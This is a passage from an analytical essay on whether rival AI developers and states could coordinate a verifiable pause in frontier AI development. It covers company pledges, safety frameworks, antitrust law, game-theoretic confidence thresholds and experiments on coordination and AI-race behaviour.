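Anthropic came closest to a conditional commitment in June 2026, in an essay on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors. Felstead reports that Anthropic wrote "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the means of verification existed and other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This statement predicts the company's conduct but does not bind it. Anthropic added that a credible pause would have to specify what would trigger it, when it would end and who would adjudicate, but it proposed none of these. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted that no other company had agreed to join.

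Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since described the condition less hopefully. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. By 7 December, he supported a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). The statements are compatible if the November remark was about pausing without China. But rivals can infer little from a promise that depends on something the speaker considers infeasible, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise doesn't depend on rivals, but it depends on the company's own opinion, which outsiders cannot check.

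The employees who signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) did not promise to slow anything themselves and could not have bound their employers. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. The petition shows rivals that senior people at several companies take the danger seriously, which is evidence about their q but weaker evidence about what their companies would do.

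Amodei's September plan has three steps. Anthropic took the first, embedded evaluators, on its own, but the other two need other parties. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei said this would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes such agreements in order of difficulty. A ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest, followed by shared testing before release, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be hardest. Amodei argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress gives up little strategic advantage. If so, a party that slows down also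 loses little if the other side cheats, so a speed limit needs less trust than a full pause.

Within days, Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. One company moved first and its main rival promised to follow, without a treaty or a formal condition. But evaluators don't slow a company down much, so this is weak evidence that a rival would match a step that does. The other two steps are similarly vague. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) observes that nobody has settled what "pacing" means or how to enforce it. Without an agreed definition, rivals cannot verify that a company is keeping to a limit.

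On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It recommends internal controls on models, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to develop standards. None of these measures is conditional on what rivals do or limits how fast anyone builds AI. The signatories had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Amodei called the accord only "a start". Its auditors and meetings might help a later agreement, but signing it gave almost no evidence of which companies would keep such an agreement.

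### Safety frameworks and earlier promises

Leading AI companies also publish safety frameworks setting out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Some contain a conditional commitment in reverse, in which the company holds back by default but may stop doing so if a rival does not hold back. OpenAI said in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

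Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2024. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

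Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if rivals don't follow make it less dangerous to adopt strict safeguards first. But they also mean that one careless developer can release all the others from their promises. Each company also decides for itself whether a rival has fallen short, at the time when it has the most to gain from deciding that the rival has.

Companies have a mixed record on earlier promises. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their pledges to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores count only what companies disclose, so a low score may reflect secrecy instead of a broken promise,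 especially on security. A rival deciding whether to trust a company sees the same public record, so it may not be able to tell which.

### Whether to pause first

Instead of relying on weak conditional promises, a company could stop unilaterally and hope that others follow. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) opposes this in *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", by which Alexander means the view that companies, employees and countries must stop regardless of whether the race continues without them. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. In the fallback, Plan C, the leading safety-minded companies pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next competitor lasts, and use that time to make their AI safe. If they stop unilaterally before then, they will no longer have the lead that Plan C requires.

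In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies with a better version of a unilateral pause, in which a company halts its capability research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause. The company can define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits every company.

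The base example shows how much the right to resume matters. Suppose both sides are racing at q = 15% and one visibly stops. If the other follows, the first gains 1.35. If the other never follows and the first never resumes, the first loses 0.85, so stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of being followed is above 39%. If the first side resumes after bearing a tenth of that loss, a 6% chance is enough. But accepting such a small loss would not prove much about the first side's sincerity, since a secret racer would accept the same loss to gain 0.95.

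Irving also disputes that conditional pauses are easier to obtain. A company that has promised to pause if others do must act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' conduct and intentions, and Irving thinks companies seldom do that. A company that paused first faces similar ambiguity when deciding whether anyone has followed. But because it has already stopped, doubt delays its decision to resume, whereas under a conditional promise doubt delays the pause itself.

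Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail and that the world needs a fallback, but doubts that the two plans compete as much as Alexander thinks. Extreme demands to stop could damage Plan C, but Mowshowitz tentatively thinks reasonable ones probably help both plans. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues that it amounts to an openly nationalistic race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side accelerate to stay ahead of the bad one. Any competitor can reason this way, and if all of them do, they race.

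In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander accepted that the leading companies might fail to agree on a pause. But Alexander denied that a side that has tried and failed to strike a bargain should then surrender, and compared surrendering to a country scrapping its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. The comparison counts against a permanent unilateral stop but not against Irving's version, in which the company goes back to racing.

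Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes much the same sequence for a country. The United States would pause as soon as possible to show China it was serious, then try hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a pause among American companies alone would be too short.

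### The antitrust problem

American companies that agree with each other to pause may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering their reasons. Felstead warns that a joint pause could fall into this category, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Even if a court did consider the reasons, it might reject safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the Sherman Act.

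The legal risk rises with the strength of the commitment. If each company in Alaga and Schuett's scheme decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor carry more risk, since one company's failed test still stops another company's work. A formal agreement carries the most risk. The promises, notifications, inspections and penalties that would persuade a rival to trust the pause would also help a prosecutor or private plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Companies that lost in court could owe triple damages, and the prospect of years of litigation may be enough to deter companies from taking part.

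This gives Irving's pause a legal advantage, because a company can stop and restart without making an agreement with its competitors. Publicly announcing the condition could still be risky. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had told investors that the company would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival did the same. The FTC treated the statement as an invitation to collude. A promise to pause for safety has a very different purpose, but it can also be a public offer to hold back if competitors do too.

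Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of steps a company takes alone, such as admitting evaluators, but companies may still need one to agree to slow down together. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests that the agencies could explain when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it outright. Such guidance would not stop private lawsuits or bind state attorneys general.

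Congress could largely remove the problem by requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei's November outline for legislation includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These limits would restrain American competitors together without an agreement between them. They would not restrain Chinese developers, so Amodei's condition for a pause would remain unmet.

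## Many developers and the evidence on behaviour

With several rivals, a pause may fail if any one of them keeps racing. Suppose a pause works only if all n developers join. If each of a developer's n−1 rivals joins independently with probability x, the chance that they all join is x^(n−1), and pausing is worth the risk for that developer only if this chance is at least p*.

The table continues the base example at q = 15%, where p* is 63% without inspection and 31% with a 50% chance of timely detection (d). The last column shows how good detection must be if a party gives each of the others even odds of joining. (The figures for groups, unequal parties and p* in what follows are this reference's own calculations.)

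| Developers | Required x, no detection | Required x, d = 50% | Required d, x = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 31% | 21% |
| 3 | 79% | 56% | 60% |
| 5 | 89% | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 88% | 99.7% |

These figures use the two-sided payoffs. A party that pauses while anyone else races gets S, and a party that joins a race gets P however many others are in it. In a real race, a party's chance of winning would fall as more rivals joined, making racing less attractive. Accounting for this lowers the figure for five developers only from 89.1% to 88.6%, because when x is that high, a failed pause usually has a single defector.

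The assumption of independence matters much more. Developers see the same evidence and often answer to the same government, so they will tend to join or refuse together. If the other four always made the same choice, five developers would be no harder to coordinate than two, and 63% confidence would be enough. A law that binds all of a country's developers has roughly this effect.

The number of developers also affects what "risk-dominant" means. With two players, cooperation is risk-dominant if it is the best reply to even odds that the other cooperates, but with five, even odds can be defined in more than one way. If each of the other four has an independent 50% chance of joining, all four join only one time in sixteen, and d must be about 90%. Game theorists also use a uniform belief, under which the number of others who join is equally likely to be anything from zero to four. All four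 then join one time in five, and d needs to be only about 68%. The uniform belief arises in models where each party has slightly different information about the payoffs. Anyone who says that inspection would make a five-party pause risk-dominant has to say which belief they mean.

### Four out of five

A threshold pledge could take effect once four of the five developers had joined. Each member would then need only three of the other four, which lowers the required x from 89% to 69%. At even odds (x = 50%), the required d falls from 90% to about 50%. Under the uniform belief, the required d is about 37%.

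This assumes that the fifth developer cannot spoil the pause, but in Papenhausen's model it can do so by racing alone. If it succeeds, the other four get −2.20 each, which is worse than the −1.35 from an ordinary race. They would still prefer their pause to a race if they thought the outsider had less than a 61% chance of finishing before they could respond. That might be true of a small company but probably not of a market leader, which could also hire the researchers and rent the chips that the others had left idle.

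The outsider is also unlikely to be a typical developer. A developer that puts q at 15% would rather join than race alone, so the outsider is more likely to be one that puts q at about 5% and wants its rivals to pause while it races.

Restraint by only some labs may also achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, AI takeoff lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under a common rule on how much they devote to research. Restraint by one lab alone achieves much less than the common rule.

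Developers could also stop one after another, but then each has a reason to wait. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies two firms that can stop developing a dangerous technology and keep earning money from what they have already built. If they trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to ruin. In a summary of the model, Clark (2026, *Import AI 468*) explains that faster news of a rival's decision doesn't always help. It rewards a firm for stopping first, because a rational rival will follow sooner, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for confirmation that the rival has stopped. At intermediate trust, faster detection can therefore eliminate the early-stopping equilibrium before even faster detection restores it. With five firms, the first to stop would be betting that four others will follow.

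### Group size in the laboratory

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment on group size. Groups of 14 to 16 people each picked a number from 1 to 7, for ten rounds. Everyone earned more when the lowest number in the group was higher, but picking a higher number cost more. If all picked 7, each earned $1.30 a round, and if all picked 1, each earned $0.70. Someone who picked 7 when another player picked 1 earned only $0.10. The lowest number fell to 1 in every group, and 72% of players picked 1 in the last round. When fixed pairs played the game instead, most pairs settled on 7.

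The calculation above predicts this difference. For a player choosing between 7 and 1, p* is 50%, which means 50% confidence in one partner in a pair, but 95% confidence in each of the other 14 players in a group of 15. Having a fixed partner probably also helps, since a player can teach that partner what to expect, and players who changed partners every round coordinated less reliably.

The same economists later ran games in which pay depended on the group's median choice instead of its lowest. Those groups tended to stay near where they started rather than sink to the bottom. This gives some support for thresholds below unanimity, although one person picking a low number in the median game could not ruin the result for everyone else, whereas a developer outside a pause might.

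### Does the basin predict cooperation?

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021), in *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games*, tested whether people cooperate more in two-player stag hunts when cooperation's basin of attraction is larger. They pooled eight earlier experiments, with 970 participants and 18 sets of conditions, and ran a new one in which people played sixteen stag hunts with different payoffs at once. In both the old and new data, cooperation was more common when its basin was larger.

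But one half was not a decisive threshold. In the earlier experiments, when cooperation was not risk-dominant, some sessions reached full cooperation by the eighth round and others had none. Dal Bó and colleagues concluded that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to cooperate. Some of the variation came from the design, since people cooperated more where they could expect to meet the same partner more often. Participants' attitudes to risk made no difference to whether they cooperated.

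The link between basin size and cooperation was stronger once people had experience. In the pooled data, Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that a basin 10 percentage points larger went with about 18 points more cooperation in the eighth round, but only about 3 points more in the first, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Both estimates control for whether cooperation was risk-dominant. A race to superintelligence may offer no practice rounds, so the first-round estimate may be more relevant. Even in the first round, people cooperated noticeably more when cooperation was risk-dominant, though it was risk-dominant in only two of the 18 sets of conditions.

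For policy, this means a lower p* makes restraint more likely but does not guarantee it. Lowering p* from 55% to 49% does not cross an important threshold, and lowering it from 49% to 20% is still worthwhile.

### An experimental AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment that paired online volunteers as rival companies, and analyses the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe move took a company forward one step, while an unsafe move took it forward one and a half and paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The risk of a setback rose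 with the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han give the expected payoffs for two simple strategies, always safe and always unsafe. If we treat these strategies as cooperation and defection, we can calculate p* for each group.

| Maximum risk | R | T | S | P | p* | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | none | 64% |
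| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3% | 56% |

Safe play becomes risk-dominant when the maximum risk passes about 66%, so the two higher-risk groups fall on opposite sides of that threshold. p* drops from 68% in one group to 3% in the other, a far larger change than most of the measures proposed for AI would bring. Yet people in both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with a true difference of at most about six percentage points in either direction.

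This counts against the argument that changing p* changes behaviour, although the two simple strategies leave out much of the game. Players could also copy their rival's last move. If they can do this, always playing safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can make one unsafe move at the start, then play safe and win by half a step at little risk. A model that includes copying does not explain the result either. At its main settings, it predicts that unsafe play will fall from 98% to 2% between the two groups. The researchers came close to the data only by assuming that players' choices were very noisy.

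The rival's previous move was a better predictor. After an unsafe move, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development roughly doubled. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker, despite the paper's title. The association was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another, and it depended on what the player had done in the previous round. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance, and they warn against reading the associations as causes.

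The experiment also differs from the AI race in ways that affect the incentives. Only the winner faced the risk, unlike doom in Papenhausen's model, so a player who fell behind was safe. The volunteers also played many rounds and could respond to one another's moves, whereas a secret sprint might leave rivals no time to respond. Still, if developers behave at all like these volunteers, a rival's visible restraint could matter more than a change in penalties, and visible acceleration could do more damage.

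In August a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), put language models in the same game. Seven models playing in pairs chose unsafe development between 17% and 83% of the time. Two small OpenAI models also played in groups of three, four and five. One chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and the other 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither chose it steadily more often as the group grew. We can learn little about the effect of group size from these results, because the payoffs changed with it too. We may also learn little about strategy. When the researchers tested another small model's understanding of the game, it recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time.

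### Leaders and laggards

Some developers are ahead of others, and theorists disagree about which should pause first. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the laggard races until it catches up, while the leader pauses once it has gone far enough beyond what safety research can handle. Only the most advanced system creates danger in their model, so the laggard adds none by catching up. *Pause from Behind* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, argues that under certain conditions the laggard should pause instead. The essay assumes a finish line, after which the winner either controls the world or loses control of an AI that kills everyone. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and both firms keep earning profits as long as they avoid disaster.

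If there is a finish line, dropping out can be rational. For a laggard with a 20% chance of winning at q = 15%, continuing to race is worth −1.86. If it drops out, it is sure to lose, but the leader no longer has to hurry. Dropping out is better if the leader uses the extra time to bring q below about 11%. The laggard has to trust the leader to do so and regard defeat as much better than doom.

A laggard may also dislike a pause because it would freeze everyone's position. If the laggard valued second place in a frozen race at −0.3 instead of 0, its p* would rise from 63% to 81%, and at −0.5 or below it would never pause. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect the incumbents. Newcomers who expect this are harder to recruit, whether or not the incumbents intend it.

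Rival companies may find a pause easier than rival states do, because a company may not much mind living under the AI of a competitor in its own country. If it is indifferent (L = 0), p* is 46% at q = 15%, and a pause between two such companies is already risk-dominant. With five such companies, though, each needs 82% confidence that each of the others will pause.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) suggests that inequality between developers can even reduce unsafe development. In its simulations, populations of 100 or more developers raced against their neighbours in a network. Unsafe development became much less common when a few developers had far more connections than the rest, but hardly changed when all had the same number. The paper suggests that regulators could influence a whole population through a small,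 well-connected minority. The frontier has too few developers for the simulation to apply directly, but a large cloud provider or chip supplier might be similarly well connected.

### Open-weight developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download and modify. Developers cannot recall published weights, so others can keep building on a model after its developer has paused. This increases the number of parties whose restraint matters.

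Openness could also remove the reason to race. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But this ideal requires everyone to publish, because a lab that publishes while its rivals stay secretive gives them its discoveries and gets none in return.

An open-weight developer can still join an agreement that applies before release. Clark describes how Thinking Machines tested its open model Inkling. Four outside organisations examined the model, and the company trained versions of it to comply with harmful requests, to see how dangerous others could make it. The company found that these versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models did. Rivals could require such tests of one another, although the tests cover only dangers that somebody has thought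 of.

### Parties that see little danger

In a large group, there is a good chance that at least one party puts q below 10%, the point at which the base example becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of seeing so little danger. With five developers, the chance that the other four are all even willing to pause is 66%, barely above the 63% a party needs in order to pause. With six, it is 59%, which is too low for an unverified pause that needs everyone to be worth attempting.

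Parties that agree about the danger can still value winning differently. In a comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a reader points out that, for an individual decision-maker, superintelligence might mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. Someone who values winning three times as highly as in the base example, with doom unchanged, is in a prisoner's dilemma until q passes 25%. Reassurance about rivals will not persuade such a person to cooperate, but a change in the payoffs might.

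### How many parties count

One counterargument is that few of these parties could build superintelligence soon, because few have enough chips. If a frontier system needs a very large cluster, only those who own or can rent one need to join a pause. The American and Chinese governments could require most of them to join, and chip suppliers could refuse to sell to anyone who stayed out. The problem would then resemble the first rows of the table more than the last.

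But as better algorithms let smaller clusters do the same work, more parties could race and the required x would rise. Chip controls could therefore make a pause among a few parties feasible at first, but the pause would have to include more parties the longer it lasted.
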